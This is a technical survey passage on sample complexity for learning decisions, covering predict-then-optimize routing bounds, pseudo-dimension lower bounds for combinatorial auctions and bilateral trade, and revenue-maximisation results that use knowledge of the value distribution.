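A driver who crosses a grid of five by five blocks without ever turning back has 60 street segments and 252 routes to choose from. With five features, k is at most 300, and for an error of a tenth of U with δ = 0.05 the bound requires about 6.5 million trips. But only differences between routes matter, and any two routes differ by detours around some of the 25 blocks, so 25 predicted numbers determine the choice. k is then at most 125, and 2.6 million trips are enough. The number of routes has much less influence. With 184,756 routes instead of 252, and k still at 300, the 6.5 million would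 grow by only about half.

A feasible set with a curved boundary has infinitely many corners, so El Balghiti and colleagues cover it with a fine grid of points and round each decision to the nearest one. The logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to r, so for linear models the required sample size grows like r²s, up to logarithmic factors.

### Using the distance from a tie

These bounds hold for the worst distribution, including one in which every prediction is close to a tie. If most predictions are clear-cut, a margin argument can give smaller bounds. The simplest case is a round feasible set, such as a disc, where the best decision is the point on the rim in the direction opposite ĉ. A small change in ĉ moves that point only slightly, unless ĉ is close to zero, where a tiny change can reverse its direction. The length of ĉ therefore measures how stable the decision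 is.

El Balghiti and colleagues replace the loss by a larger one that penalises insecure decisions. For a chosen margin γ, a prediction longer than γ keeps its ordinary loss. A shorter one has the loss

(‖ĉ‖/γ) · loss + (1 − ‖ĉ‖/γ) · (the largest possible loss for c).

This has no jumps. On a feasible set whose boundary has curvature at least μ in a suitable sense (μ-strong convexity), it changes at a rate of at most 5‖c‖/(γμ) as ĉ moves. The expected loss is then at most the average margin loss on the sample plus

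10√2 · C · R / (γμ) + U·√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ),

where C is the greatest length of a cost vector and R is the Rademacher complexity of the predictions themselves. For linear models with ‖B‖ ≤ β and features of length at most X, R is at most βX·√(2r/N). The number of features s has dropped out, so a model with thousands of features does not necessarily need more data. A wide margin shrinks the complexity term but raises the average margin loss. The modeller may choose γ after seeing the data, at the price of a factor of two and a small additional term.

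On a polyhedron, two corners can tie as optimal decisions even when the prediction ĉ is far from zero. In a later version of the paper, El Balghiti and colleagues extend the argument to polyhedra by measuring the distance from ĉ to the nearest prediction with more than one optimal decision.

### Faster rates

The bounds so far shrink like 1/√N, but near-ties are also the cases in which a mistake adds the least travel time. Suppose the expected difference between the two routes' travel times is spread evenly between −20 and 20 minutes from day to day, and a model always errs by η minutes in favour of route 2. It chooses wrongly only when route 1 is faster by less than η. That happens on a fraction η/40 of days and adds η/2 minutes on average, so the expected loss is η²/80. Doubling the error from 2 to 4 minutes raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.2 minutes per trip.

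Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that this quadratic law holds for small errors on any bounded polyhedron, if the expected costs have a smooth enough density. In their simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the extra loss grew as the error to a power between 1.980 and 2.016. So if the prediction error shrinks like 1/√N, as it does for a correctly specified linear regression, the extra loss shrinks like 1/N. This rate is not guaranteed if the model family does not contain the right model.

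Minimising the loss on a sample is computationally intractable even for linear models, so in practice people train on a convex substitute, usually SPO+. Uniform bounds cover this model too, but they do not show that it is close to the best in the family. For polyhedra, *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) proves that training on SPO+ comes within order N^(−1/4) of the best, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples. The result also covers records that depend on earlier ones, as in a time series. Training methods that take the decisions into account can become prohibitively slow when the optimisation problem is hard to solve. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) proposes a substitute that uses the geometry of the problem but takes little compute, and uses a link to least squares regression to bound the extra loss.

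*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) instead replaces the loss with a robust version that has no jumps, so standard bounds apply without counting corners. More robust formulations need fewer samples, but the guarantee is for the robust loss, not the original one.

### When to bound decisions first

For a single decision that maximises a score linear in the parameters, the two methods give nearly the same bound, because a and d are about equal and there are at most L²/2 hyperplanes. Counting regions is better when far fewer hyperplanes matter, as with additive buyers, and when many buyers choose in turn. It also suits VCG-style auctions, where revenue depends on n + 1 allocations and a label would have to include all of them.

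Bounding decisions first is preferable when the rule has no convenient parameter space. For example, a decision tree that assigns a route to each leaf has settings that are not points in Euclidean space, such as which feature to split on and which route to assign. Its labellings are still easy to count. A tree with eight leaves has 429 possible shapes, 252⁸ ways to assign routes, and seven splits, each with at most 5(N + 1) distinct versions for five features. Massart's lemma then gives the same accuracy with about 123,000 trips, against 2.6 million for the linear model. The tree may still predict worse routes, since the bound only ensures that its average on the sample will not be much too optimistic.

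## Proving that a family needs many samples

An upper bound shows that some number of samples is enough, but far fewer might do. To show that the exponential bounds for affine maximiser auctions (AMAs) and their relatives are not just the result of loose proofs, theorists look for a large set of instances where the family can make revenue high or low on each one independently of the others.

### From a shattered set to a lower bound

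Suppose there are k instances such that, for every subset H of them, some auction in the family earns r on each instance in H and 0 on the others. The family then shatters the k instances, so its pseudo-dimension is at least k. Let each instance occur with probability 1/k, and give the seller N records, where N is at most k/2. Some auction in the family acts as a look-up table for her records, earning r on every instance in them and 0 on the others. Its sample average is r, but its expected revenue is at most r/2, because at least half of the instances are missing from the records.

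Once N is much larger than k, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Let H be the set of instances that each make up more than 1/k of the records. The auction for this H has a sample average that exceeds its expected revenue by about 0.4·r·√(k/N). Bringing every auction's sample average within ε of its expected revenue therefore takes at least about 0.16·k·(r/ε)² records, a number that scales with k and ε in the same way as the standard upper bound.

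Item prices give the simplest example. One additive buyer faces m items, and in instance j she values item j at 3 and everything else at 0. The seller earns 2 from instance j by pricing item j at 2, and nothing by pricing it at 0. The seller can choose each price independently, so the pseudo-dimension is at least m. Balcan and colleagues gave this argument in 2018 and showed that the bound rises to nm if each of n buyers has her own prices. The same bounds hold for second-price auctions with reserves, because a lone bidder pays the reserve. The upper bounds, O(m log m) and O(nm log(nm)), are therefore tight up to the logarithmic factor.

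### λ-auctions

With two bidders and two items, a λ-auction (an AMA without bidder weights) has nine boosts, one for each allocation. Two of the allocations give one item to each bidder. In split P, Ann gets item 1 and Bob gets item 2, and in split Q, Ann gets item 2 and Bob gets item 1. In instance P, each bidder has value 1 for the item they get in split P and no value for the other. Instance Q is defined the same way from split Q.

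The seller chooses a boost of 0 or 0.5 for each split and gives the seven other allocations a boost of 0.5. If she gives split P a boost of 0, then in instance P its total of values and boost is 2. Every other allocation has a total of at most 1.5, so she chooses split P. Without Ann, the best total is 1.5, which comes from giving Bob item 2 and keeping item 1, with a boost of 0.5. Under split P, Bob's value plus the boost is only 1, so Ann pays the difference of 0.5. By symmetry Bob also pays 0.5, and the revenue is 1.

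If split P has a boost of 0.5, the total without Ann is still 1.5, but Bob's value plus the boost is now also 1.5. Ann and Bob both pay nothing. The boost on split Q does not affect either calculation, so the seller controls the two instances separately.

| Boost on split P | Boost on split Q | Revenue in instance P | Revenue in instance Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
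| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Bob never want the same item, so VCG would earn nothing here. Now suppose every allocation except one split gets a boost of 0.5. When that split wins, each winner's bid has caused the loss of the boost, so each pays 0.5.

Balcan and colleagues proved the general version in 2016. They use one instance for each of the nᵐ − n allocations that sell every item and do not give them all to one bidder. In that instance, each bidder values each item she receives under the allocation at 1 and every other item at 0. The seller sets the boost on an allocation to 0 if its instance is in H, and all other boosts to 1 − γ, where γ is any constant between 0 and 1. The example above has γ = 0.5.

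The matching allocation is worth m to the bidders and any other allocation is worth at most m − 1, so a boost below 1 cannot change which allocation wins. In an instance in H, at least two bidders win and each pays 1 − γ, so the revenue is at least 2 − 2γ. In all other instances the revenue is 0. For two bidders and ten items, the construction has 1,022 instances. With γ = 0.5, the seller therefore needs about 65,000 records to bring every auction within 0.05, by the formula above.

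With three bidders and ten items, the construction has 59,046 instances, while counting regions gives an upper bound of about 100 million on the pseudo-dimension. Each additional item widens the gap, because it triples the lower bound and roughly quadruples the upper bound. The lower bound also holds for AMAs, which include all λ-auctions. The bidders in the construction are additive and all their values are 0 or 1, so the growth remains exponential even for bidders with simple preferences.

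### VVCAs and bundle reserves

In a virtual valuation combinatorial auction (VVCA), an allocation's boost is a sum of one term per bidder, each depending only on that bidder's bundle, so the seller cannot boost every allocation separately. She can still boost each split of all the items between Ann and Bob separately, because no two splits give either of them the same bundle.

Balcan and colleagues again use one instance for each of the 2ᵐ − 2 splits in which Ann and Bob both get something. The terms for the two bundles in a split are 0 if the split's instance is in H, and every other term is (1 − γ)/2. In an instance in H, removing Ann would let the seller give Bob everything and gain the term for that bundle. Ann therefore pays at least (1 − γ)/2, as does Bob, so the revenue is at least 1 − γ. In an instance outside H, the matching split already has the largest possible boost, so nobody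 pays anything.

For ten items, this construction gives 1,022 instances, about half the 2,050 parameters of a two-bidder VVCA. It still works with additional bidders who have zero values and no boosts, but they add no instances, so this lower bound does not grow with n.

Mixed bundling auctions with a reserve price for each item have a polynomial upper bound. If the seller could instead set a separate reserve for every bundle, the exponential growth would return. To see this, suppose the number of items m is even and Ann is the only bidder. There is one instance for each set T of m/2 items, in which Ann values T and every set of more than m/2 items at 1, and all other sets at 0. The seller sets a reserve of 0 for bundles of fewer than m/2 items and 1 − γ for bundles of more than m/2. For each bundle of exactly m/2 items, she can choose either 0 or 1 − γ.

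Ann gets T, and the seller keeps the other half of the items. Without Ann, the seller would keep everything, which the seller counts as worth 1 − γ. Ann pays 1 − γ minus the reserve on the half the seller keeps, so she pays 1 − γ if that reserve is 0 and nothing if it is 1 − γ. (If it is 0, a tie may give Ann more items than T, but she pays the same.) Each set T leaves the seller a different half, so the seller can set Ann's payment in each instance separately.

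The number of instances is the number of ways to choose half the items, C(m, m/2), which is about 0.8·2ᵐ/√m, or 252 for ten items. The 2016 paper gives 4ᵐ/√m instead, which would be about 332,000 for ten items, although ten items have only 1,024 bundles. That expression has the order of C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose half of 2m items. No other construction can reach the printed value, because a region-counting argument bounds the pseudo-dimension for one bidder and ten items below 60,000. The corrected bound is still exponential in the number of items.

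### What these constructions leave open

Balcan and colleagues prove that uniform convergence fails for λ-auctions when the number of samples is much smaller than nᵐ, because for every sample that small, some auction has average revenue on the sample far above its expected revenue. They conclude that no algorithm can learn λ-auctions from so few samples, but their proof does not establish this, because a learning algorithm does not have to choose that auction.

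When H is the set of all instances, the same construction gives an auction that earns at least 2 − 2γ on every instance, including those missing from the sample. On the sampled instances, it earns exactly as much as the misleading auction.

The λ-auctions include an even better one, which sets a reserve price just below 1 on each item. In every instance, each item has one bidder who values it at 1, so this auction sells everything for almost m. The total value is m, so no truthful auction in which bidders never lose by taking part can earn more. A learner who always outputs these reserve prices is therefore nearly optimal for this distribution without looking at any data.

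A seller who picks an empirical optimum may still do badly. Suppose she sets every reserve price to exactly 1, with ties broken in favour of a sale, which earns m on every instance. Of the nᵐ − n allocations, she then adds a boost of just under 1 to each one whose instance is missing from her records. Revenue on the recorded instances stays at m, so the new auction is also an empirical optimum. On a missing instance, each winner now pays almost 1 less. With three bidders and ten items, an instance with three winners earns about 7 instead of 10. She has no basis in her records for preferring the first auction, and most of the 59,046 instances will be missing unless the sample is very large.

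Khalife and Lodi (2025), in *How hard is learning to cut?*, explain that uniform convergence guarantees that the empirical optimum does well, but the empirical optimum can also do well without it, and other learning methods may succeed with fewer samples than the empirical optimum needs. A lower bound on the pseudo-dimension therefore mainly concerns uniform convergence. They credit Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with first pointing out, in 2009, that learning can succeed without uniform convergence.

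### Lower bounds that apply to every learner

A proof that learning itself needs many samples must show that every method fails with too few, including one that ignores its data and always outputs the same auction. This requires several distributions such that an auction that is good for one is bad for another. The λ-auction construction does not have this property, because raising revenue on one instance never lowers it on another.

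Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, and each wants a single item, equally likely to be any of the m items. For each item, a fair coin toss before the first sale decides whether every buyer who wants it values it at 1 or at 2. If the seller has no record of anyone wanting item j, a price of 1 earns 1 for certain, and a price of 2 earns 2 or nothing with equal probability. Both earn 1 on average, and no other price does better. A seller who knew the values would earn 1.5 on average, so the seller loses 0.5 on average whenever a buyer wants an item that is missing from the records.

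When the seller has half as many records as items, about 60 per cent of the items are missing from them, and she loses about 0.3 per sale whatever method she uses. The number of records she needs therefore grows at least in proportion to m, the number of items. Dughmi, Han and Nisan proved an exponential bound of this kind in 2014 for a buyer whose values for different items are correlated.

For classifiers, shattering guarantees conflicts, because a distribution can give either label to any point in a shattered set. The VC dimension therefore determines how many samples are needed for learning as well as for uniform convergence.

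When predictions are numbers, the size of the differences also matters. A family *fat-shatters* a set of instances at margin τ if each instance can be given a target so that the family produces every pattern of values above and below the targets, always by at least τ. The *fat-shattering dimension* at margin τ is the size of the largest such set. The pseudo-dimension ignores the margin, so it can be infinite even when uniform convergence holds. For example, suppose the functions in a family can take the value 0 or 1/i on the i-th instance, in any combination. The family shatters any finite set of instances, but at margin 0.05 it fat-shatters only sets drawn from the first ten. The λ-auctions fat-shatter all nᵐ − n of their instances at margin 1 − γ, so their large pseudo-dimension does matter for uniform convergence.

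Khalife and Lodi quote a lower bound on learning from a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett. It concerns learners who predict numerical labels with functions between 0 and 1, and who want their expected squared error to be within ε of the best in the family with probability above 99 per cent. For any α below 1/4, they need at least

(F − 1)/(16α)

samples, where F is the fat-shattering dimension at margin ε/α. With ε = 0.05 and α = 1/8, the margin is 0.4 and the bound is (F − 1)/2.

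This theorem requires labels that can conflict. Khalife and Lodi set every label to 0 to apply it to choosing cutting planes in integer programming, where the aim is to minimise a score. But a family that fat-shatters a set of instances contains a function that is low on all of them, and a learner may output that function. To apply the theorem to a score without labels, one must therefore also show that the best choices conflict.

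### A family with unbounded pseudo-dimension

Learning can be possible even when the pseudo-dimension is infinite. In bilateral trade, a broker mediates between a seller who values a good at s and a buyer who values it at b, both between 0 and 1. The broker's profit is what the buyer pays minus what the seller receives. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) studies all truthful mechanisms in which neither side loses by taking part.

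Each such mechanism corresponds to a set of pairs (s, b) at which trade happens. If the set contains a pair, it must also contain every pair with a lower s and a higher b. The seller receives the highest s at which the trade would still happen, and the buyer pays the lowest b at which it would. The boundary of the set can be any rising curve, so no finite list of parameters describes the family.

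To see that the pseudo-dimension is infinite, take any number of pairs on the line b = s + ½, such as (0.1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.7). For any subset of these pairs, there is a mechanism that trades at the pairs in the subset and wherever s is lower and b is higher than at one of them, but not at the other pairs on the line. At each pair in the subset, the seller receives s and the buyer pays b, so the broker earns ½. At the other pairs, the broker earns nothing.

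Uniform convergence therefore fails at every sample size. Suppose the pairs are spread evenly along this line from (0, ½) to (½, 1), and the broker has N records. The mechanism built from his records earns ½ on each of them, the most any mechanism could earn, so it is an empirical optimum. In the next trade, however, it will almost surely earn nothing. Di Gregorio and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a mechanism earns nothing on the records but at least ¼ in expectation. This mechanism trades at every pair on or above the line, except in tiny notches around the recorded pairs.

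The broker cannot solve the problem by searching over a grid fixed in advance. Suppose the pairs (0, ½) and (δ, 1) are equally likely, for a tiny δ. The best mechanism trades at both and earns about ¾, but any mechanism whose boundary follows a grid coarser than δ earns only about ½, because it has to charge both buyers the same price.

Di Gregorio and colleagues instead start from the empirical optimum and simplify it. Its boundary can follow horizontal and vertical lines through the recorded values, so a shortest-path algorithm finds it efficiently. They lay a grid of width ε over the square, keep only the points where the boundary crosses a grid line, and join neighbouring points by a step that goes right and then up. The new mechanism trades wherever the old one did, and earns at most 2ε less on any of those trades. If the records in the line example are dense compared with ε, the new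 mechanism also trades at nearly all the pairs between them and earns at least ½ − 2ε on each.

The simplified mechanism depends on at most 4/ε of the records, so the rest can serve as a fresh test of it. A union bound over the at most N^(10/ε) candidates shows that about 1/ε³ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. To reduce this to 1/ε², Di Gregorio and colleagues compare the simplified versions of a mechanism on grids of width ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If moving to a finer grid lowers expected profit by a lot, the mechanism cannot be near the best, so its sample average does not have to be accurate. Otherwise the change in profit has a small variance, and its sample average converges quickly.

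About 1/ε² samples are also necessary for the broker, and the proof uses two distributions over pairs of seller and buyer values. The pair (0, 1) occurs with probability (1 + ε)/2 under one distribution and (1 − ε)/2 under the other, and the pair (¼, ¾) occurs the rest of the time. A mechanism that trades only at (0, 1) can earn 1 there. A mechanism that also trades at (¼, ¾) can charge the buyer at most ¾ and must pay the seller at least ¼, so it earns at most ½ on either pair. The better choice depends on which pair is more common, and the wrong one earns ε/2 less in expectation. Telling the two distributions apart takes about 1/ε² samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the broker needs no more data than a seller choosing a single posted price, although uniform convergence fails for every sample size.

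The failure depends on distributions that concentrate on a line or a few points. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that uniform convergence holds for the whole family when the distribution of the pairs is smooth. The proof bounds each mechanism's profit above and below by two simpler functions whose expectations are close. It is enough to have on the order of 1/(ε²σ) samples, up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the smoothness and is smaller for more concentrated distributions. The constant factor is about ten billion, so the result shows how the requirement grows but not how many records a broker should collect.

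## Using knowledge of the distribution

The sample sizes so far must be large enough for every distribution of bids, including one that produces only the instances in a shattered set. A seller who cannot collect that many records may still know something about her bidders. She can use it to tighten the bound for her family of auctions, or to aim for the best auction of any kind instead of restricting herself to that family.

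### Adding up errors item by item

Suppose additive buyers face a posted price for each item. Total revenue is the sum of the revenues from each item, and one item's price does not affect another's sales. The seller can therefore bound the error for each item using the Rademacher complexity of its revenue functions and add the bounds, as in the 2016 bound for affine maximiser auctions. If item j can earn at most Uⱼ, its error is of order Uⱼ/√N, because the revenue functions for a single price have pseudo-dimension 2. The total error is of order (U₁ + … + Uₘ)/√N.

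In their 2018 paper, Balcan and colleagues combine this with the assumption that the distribution is item-independent, meaning that a bidder's values for different items are independent, although different bidders' values for the same item may be correlated. The highest values for all the items can therefore occur in the same instance, so U equals U₁ + … + Uₘ and the error is of order U/√N for any number of items and buyers.

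With the explicit constants from earlier and U = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 5,150 profiles are enough whether there are ten items or a thousand. For ten items, the worst-case upper bound of 195 on the pseudo-dimension leads to about 345,000 profiles. The same argument applies to second-price auctions with a common reserve for each item. With separate prices or reserves for each of the n bidders, the error is of order U·√(n log n/N). For a menu of ℓ lotteries per item, it is of order U·√(ℓ log ℓ/N).

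Pseudo-dimension alone cannot give this result. The pseudo-dimension of item prices is at least m, as shown earlier with instances in which the buyer wants only one item. It does not depend on the distribution, so any bound that depends on the distribution only through U must contain a factor of √m. Item-independence rules out a distribution that produces only those instances. If each item is worth 3 or 0 independently of the others, the buyer sometimes values all m items at 3, so U is 3m. In the shattered set, revenue never exceeds 3, so U is 3, but the Uⱼ still add up to 3m. Splitting by item therefore gives an error of order 3m/√N there, which is worse than the pseudo-dimension bound.

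The guarantee is still relative to U, which grows with the number of items. If 100 items can each earn up to $10 but earn $2 on average, U is $1,000 and the expected revenue is $200, so an error of a tenth of U is half the expected revenue.

### Discounting rare high values

U also causes trouble when only a few buyers could ever produce such a revenue. Suppose that the most any auction in the family could earn from an instance exceeds some amount a with probability at most b. Balcan and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity on the sample is then of order

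√( (Pdim/N) · [ a² + U²·( b + √(ln(1/δ)/N³) ) ] ).

The proof divides the sample into ordinary records and outliers. The ordinary records contribute as if the largest revenue were a, and the outliers contribute little because there are few of them.

The two-part tariff for four units has a pseudo-dimension of at most 27. Suppose that one buyer in a thousand might pay up to $1,000, that nobody else would pay more than $50, and that the seller wants an error of at most $5. With U = $1,000, the explicit worst-case bound requires about 35 million records. Dividing the sample as in the proof, with the same constants, reduces this to about 400,000. Part of the remaining requirement comes from the term U·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), which still contains the full U and requires 60,000 records by itself.

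The seller need not know a in advance. She can sort her records by the most that any tariff could earn from them and take the value that only a fraction b of them exceed. The true probability of exceeding that value is at most b plus an error of order √(ln(1/δ)/N). With the hidden constant set to 1, this error is nearly 0.003 at 400,000 records, which is more than the one in a thousand she started from. Allowing for it raises the number of records she needs to about 600,000.

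### Choosing how rich a family to search

Cinemas often charge children, students, adults and pensioners different prices. With k groups and m items, a seller sets km prices. Splitting a group never lowers the highest average profit she can get on the sample, because she can still charge both new groups the same prices. To decide how many groups to use, she needs to subtract from this average a penalty that grows with k. Balcan and colleagues call this structural profit maximisation.

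The seller gives each k a weight w(k), with weights that add up to at most 1, and applies the standard bound to each k with failure probability δ·w(k). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds then hold together. For additive buyers the penalty is of order

U·√( km·log(nm)/N ) + U·√( ln(1/(δ·w(k)))/N ).

Suppose there are 12 buyers, two items and U = $100. The seller considers schemes with 1, 2, 4 or 12 groups, each subdividing the one before. She gives each scheme a weight of ¼ and sets δ = 0.05. The table uses the explicit bound and illustrative sample averages, which are the same for both sample sizes.

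| Groups | Limit on pseudo-dimension | Sample average | Penalty, 100,000 records | Guaranteed revenue | Penalty, 1,000,000 records | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | $40 | $8.0 | $32.0 | $2.8 | $37.2 |
| 2 | 71 | $46 | $11.3 | $34.7 | $4.0 | $42.0 |
| 4 | 162 | $49 | $16.0 | $33.0 | $5.8 | $43.2 |
| 12 | 574 | $52 | $27.1 | $24.9 | $10.0 | $42.0 |

With 100,000 records she should use two groups, and with a million she should use four. If she had applied the penalty for 12 groups to every row, she would have chosen 12 groups in both cases. The weights matter much less than the pseudo-dimension. Lowering a weight from 1/4 to 1/1000 adds only about 24 cents to the penalty at 100,000 records.

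This calculation assumes that she fixes the groups before she looks at the records. Balcan and colleagues state their theorem for a seller who also chooses which buyers go into which group, but their bound doesn't account for that choice. Suppose there is one item and n buyers, and in instance i buyer i values the item at 3 and all others value it at 0. The seller can earn either 1 or 2 on each instance independently by charging some buyers 1 and the others 2. Auctions with two price groups therefore have a pseudo-dimension of at least n, while the published bound grows only like log n. There are at most kⁿ ways to form the groups, so a union bound repairs the theorem by adding n·ln k to the logarithm in the second term. For four groups of 12 buyers and 100,000 records, this raises the bound by about 50 cents.

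The same method works for affine maximiser auctions, where the seller can penalise an auction according to how many allocations it boosts.

### The best auction for one item

All of these bounds compare the seller's auction with the best one in her family. For a single item, she can aim for the best auction of all, because Roger Myerson worked out its form in 1981 for bidders whose values are independent. If bidder i's value has distribution function Fᵢ and density fᵢ, her *virtual value* is

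φᵢ(v) = v − (1 − Fᵢ(v))/fᵢ(v).

The bidder with the highest virtual value wins and pays the lowest bid with which she would still have won. If every virtual value is negative, nobody wins. Suppose Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 200. A value of v then gives a virtual value of 2v − 100 for Ann and 2v − 200 for Bob. If Ann bids 70 and Bob bids 110, their virtual values are 40 and 20, so Ann wins and pays 60.

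A seller who has only records must estimate these functions, and the density f is hard to estimate at any particular value. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many records she needs to earn a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. Some restriction on the distribution is necessary. If a buyer's value is M² with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise, the best price earns M on average, but for large M the seller will probably see only zeros and cannot guess M.

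Cole and Roughgarden therefore assume that the distributions are *regular*, meaning that the virtual value never falls as v rises. Some of their results concern the smaller class with a *monotone hazard rate* (MHR), where f/(1 − F) never falls. Uniform and exponential distributions are MHR. The regular distribution with the heaviest tail is F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + 1).

They run Myerson's auction on the recorded frequencies, after removing the very highest values, and prove that on the order of (n¹⁰/ε⁷)·ln³(n/ε) records are enough. They also prove that the number of records must grow at least roughly in proportion to n. This is surprising, because one record per bidder is enough to get a quarter of the optimal revenue, and if all bidders have the same regular distribution, the number needed does not depend on n. The lower bound uses bidders whose distributions have unknown maximum values. When a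 bid is higher than any on record, the seller cannot tell whether it is at that bidder's maximum, where the virtual value equals the bid, or below it, where the virtual value is much lower.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) closed the gap between the two bounds up to logarithmic factors.

| Bidders' values | Guarantee | Records needed, up to logarithmic factors |
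|---|---|---|
| Regular | fraction 1 − ε of the optimum | n/ε³ |
| MHR | fraction 1 − ε of the optimum | n/ε² |
| Between 1 and H | fraction 1 − ε of the optimum | nH/ε² |
| Between 0 and 1 | within ε of the optimum | n/ε² |

For five regular bidders and ε = 0.1, n/ε³ is 5,000, while Cole and Roughgarden's n¹⁰/ε⁷ is about 10¹⁴.

Guo and colleagues make the estimated distribution pessimistic. If a fraction q of a bidder's recorded values are at least v, they lower q by about √(q(1 − q)/N) and run Myerson's auction on the lowered frequencies. With 10,000 records, if 1 per cent of them reach a given value, that frequency drops to 0.9 per cent. If only one record reaches it, the frequency drops to zero, so a single unusually high bid cannot set the price. The seller does not need to know which row of the table applies to her.

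Lowering the frequencies is safe because of a property called strong revenue monotonicity. If the true values tend to be higher than the estimated ones, the auction that is optimal for the estimate earns at least as much on the true distribution as on the estimated one. The optimal revenue for a slightly lowered distribution is also close to the true optimum. Guo and colleagues prove that telling the two distributions apart takes at least about N/n records, which is a large multiple of 1/ε² if N is a large multiple of n/ε². But when values lie between 0 and 1, about 1/ε² records are enough to estimate the revenue of any one auction to within ε. If an auction's revenue differed by more than ε between the two distributions, running it on that many records would tell them apart, so no auction's revenue can differ by more than ε.

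A union bound over a grid of auctions gives a worse result. With about 1/ε grid values for each bidder, Myerson's auction depends only on how the n/ε virtual values and zero are ordered. For five bidders and ε = 0.1 there are 51! possible orders, whose logarithm is about 152. In general the logarithm grows like n/ε, so the union bound requires on the order of n/ε³ records even for bounded values.

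### Many items with independent values

When several items are for sale, nobody knows the form of the best auction, and the auction that earns the most on the records can be useless. Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2014), in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, give an example with independent values. Suppose one unit-demand buyer faces 1,000 items. Each item is worth 1 to her with probability 5 per cent, 2 with probability 0.005 per cent, and 0 otherwise. A price of 1 on every item earns almost 1 on average.

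The following menu earns the most possible revenue from the recorded buyers. Every item costs 2. For each recorded buyer who values no item at 2, the menu also offers a lottery, priced at 1, that gives a random one of the roughly 50 items she wants and is worth exactly 1 to her. A new buyer also wants about 50 items, but probably only two or three of them are in any given lottery, so each lottery is worth about 0.05 to her and she doesn't buy one. The menu earns money only from the 5 per cent of new buyers who value some item at 2, or about 0.1 per buyer.

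*The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (Gonczarowski and Weinberg, 2018) avoids this by using the independence of values across bidders and items. Gonczarowski and Weinberg round the values, treat the recorded frequencies for each bidder and item as a separate distribution, and look for the best auction for the product of these distributions. A lottery that fits one recorded buyer earns little on this product, because it contains every combination of the recorded values.

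The number of auctions this procedure can produce is small enough for a union bound. With K possible rounded values, the frequencies for each bidder and item consist of K counts between 0 and N, so n bidders and m items give at most (N + 1)^(nmK) possible sets of frequencies. For two bidders, two items, K = 20 and a million records, the natural logarithm of this number is about 1,105, and the union bound gives an error of 2.4 per cent of U. The full proof must also account for rounding and truthfulness, which increases the number of records required.

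Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove that, when all values are independent and lie between 0 and H, a number of records polynomial in n, m, H, 1/ε, 1/η and ln(1/δ) is enough to come within ε of the best auction in which no bidder expects to gain more than η by lying. For one bidder, or for one item, the learned auction is exactly truthful. For several bidders and items, the known way to remove the remaining incentive to lie requires exponentially many records, and they leave open whether polynomially many could suffice. Their procedure also assumes a solver that finds near-optimal multi-item auctions for known distributions, and nobody knows an efficient one.

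Cai and Daskalakis (2017), in *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples*, obtain simpler auctions by accepting a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. The bidders arrive in turn. In one type of auction, each can buy a single item at a price set for her. In the other, each pays an entry fee and can then buy any of the remaining items. The result covers XOS valuations, in which a bundle's value is the largest of several additive ones, and so includes additive and unit-demand bidders. Values for different items must be independent, and each must have a bounded or regular distribution. Polynomially many records are enough, and the computation takes polynomial time if all bidders are additive, if all are unit-demand, or if their valuations come from the same distribution.

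For additive bidders, a good auction is sometimes VCG with entry fees, whose pseudo-dimension is exponential in the number of bidders, so Cai and Daskalakis could not have used pseudo-dimension. They instead use the fact that, if a buyer's values for the other items are fixed, the values of one item at which she picks a given bundle form an interval. Suppose the seller knows the distribution function of each item's value to within ε. Replacing one item's true distribution with the estimate changes the probability of any interval by at most 2ε. Replacing all m distributions in turn therefore changes the probability that she picks any given bundle by at most 2mε, although there are 2ᵐ bundles.

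This argument needs only the separate distribution of each item's value. Cai and Daskalakis point out that the seller can estimate these distributions from market research, or from bids in earlier non-truthful auctions that sold the items one by one, as long as the estimates are close to the true distributions.

Independence does not always reduce the number of records needed. In *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, Teng and Wang (2025) study a single unit-demand buyer whose m values are independent and lie between 0 and 1. They prove that m/ε² records are necessary and sufficient to learn the best item prices, up to logarithmic factors. They present this as an improvement on m²/ε², but counting regions already gives m·log m/ε² without assuming independence. The lower bound is new, and it shows that independence cannot help much here. Unlike in the additive case, U stays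 at 1 however many items there are.

Teng and Wang also show why the method for one item does not carry over directly. Suppose the buyer values item A at 0.5 and item B at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Prices of 0.5 and 1 earn 0.75 on average, if ties go to the more expensive item. If the value of A rises to 0.6 in one case out of ten, the buyer always takes A in those cases, and average revenue at the same prices falls to 0.725. Higher values can therefore mean lower revenue, so prices may earn less on the true distribution than on a pessimistic estimate of it. Teng and Wang prove that the drop is small when the two distributions are close, which is enough for their bound.

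### When values are correlated

If the item values are not independent, polynomially many records may not be enough to earn even a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. Dughmi and colleagues prove this for one unit-demand buyer whose m values lie between 1 and H. For every H below 2^(m/400), there is a distribution on which any auction with a description shorter than 2^(m/400) bits earns at most a fraction of order 1/log H of the optimum. The records describe any auction the seller computes from them, so she needs exponentially many records in m to do better.

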